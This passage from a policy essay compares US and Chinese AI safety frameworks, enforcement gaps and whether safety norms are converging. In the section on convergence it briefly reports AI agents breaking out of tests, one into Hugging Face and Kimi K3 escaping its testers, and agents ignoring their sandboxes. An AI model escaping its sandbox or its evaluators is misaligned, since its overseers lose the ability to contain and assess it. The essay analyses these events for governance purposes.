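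American practice is also changing. Anthropic has withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause, so a Chinese developer that copied its 2025 policy would now have a stricter written policy than Anthropic does. The US government has gone from rejecting guardrails to promising joint ones in two months.

One little-noticed convergence is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all now make some of their safety rules depend on what other developers have built or released. If one of them releases something dangerous, the others' rules may loosen.

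### Enforcement

The United States and China can each enforce some rules at home, such as California's law on frontier developers or China's approval of chatbots, but nobody can enforce rules across the border. Their understanding on keeping humans in charge of military AI is typical. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

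At the Security Council, Dario Amodei proposed that governments start with narrow agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which need the least trust. Verification would require each country to let the other, or someone the other trusts, inspect its models and data centres, while the United States is still tightening its limits on China's access to chips. Three days before the Shenzhen talks, the Commerce Department restricted the chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

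### Convergence or imitation

Tse argues that safety norms are converging. The best support for this view is that developers in China and the United States keep running into the same failures. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and Kimi K3 escaped its British testers a few weeks later. Engineers in Beijing and San Francisco both have reason to fix an agent that ignores its sandbox, without a summit to persuade them. Some Chinese companies have also made sacrifices for caution, as Moonshot did when it gave up part of its model's performance.

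I haven't found anyone who fully argues the opposite case, that Chinese developers have copied the safety documents but not the testing that gives them meaning. Several critics hold parts of it. The China Media Project and Asia Society both see Chinese companies' safety work largely as a response to what the state wants. The strongest evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which found that few of the Chinese releases it counted came with a safety result by launch day. Critics of the American frameworks suspect the companies that wrote them of something similar.

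The cyber restrictions of autumn 2026 can't show whether norms are converging, because Beijing was proposing export controls on attack tools at the same time. Biology and loss of control would be a better test, since Chinese regulators have put less pressure on companies in those areas. SemiAnalysis could repeat its count in 2027 for flagship models only, checking whether developers had published results in both areas by each model's launch day. If most of the nine developers it covers had done so, and some of the results were unflattering, I would take that as strong evidence of convergence. If they published more policies but few results, imitation would be the better description.

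Outsiders could also check whether developers follow their policies. DeepSeek says it will withhold weights in some circumstances, and Concordia AI or UK AISI could test each model the company releases against the red lines it cites. A released model that clearly crossed one of those lines would be stronger evidence than the wording of the policy.
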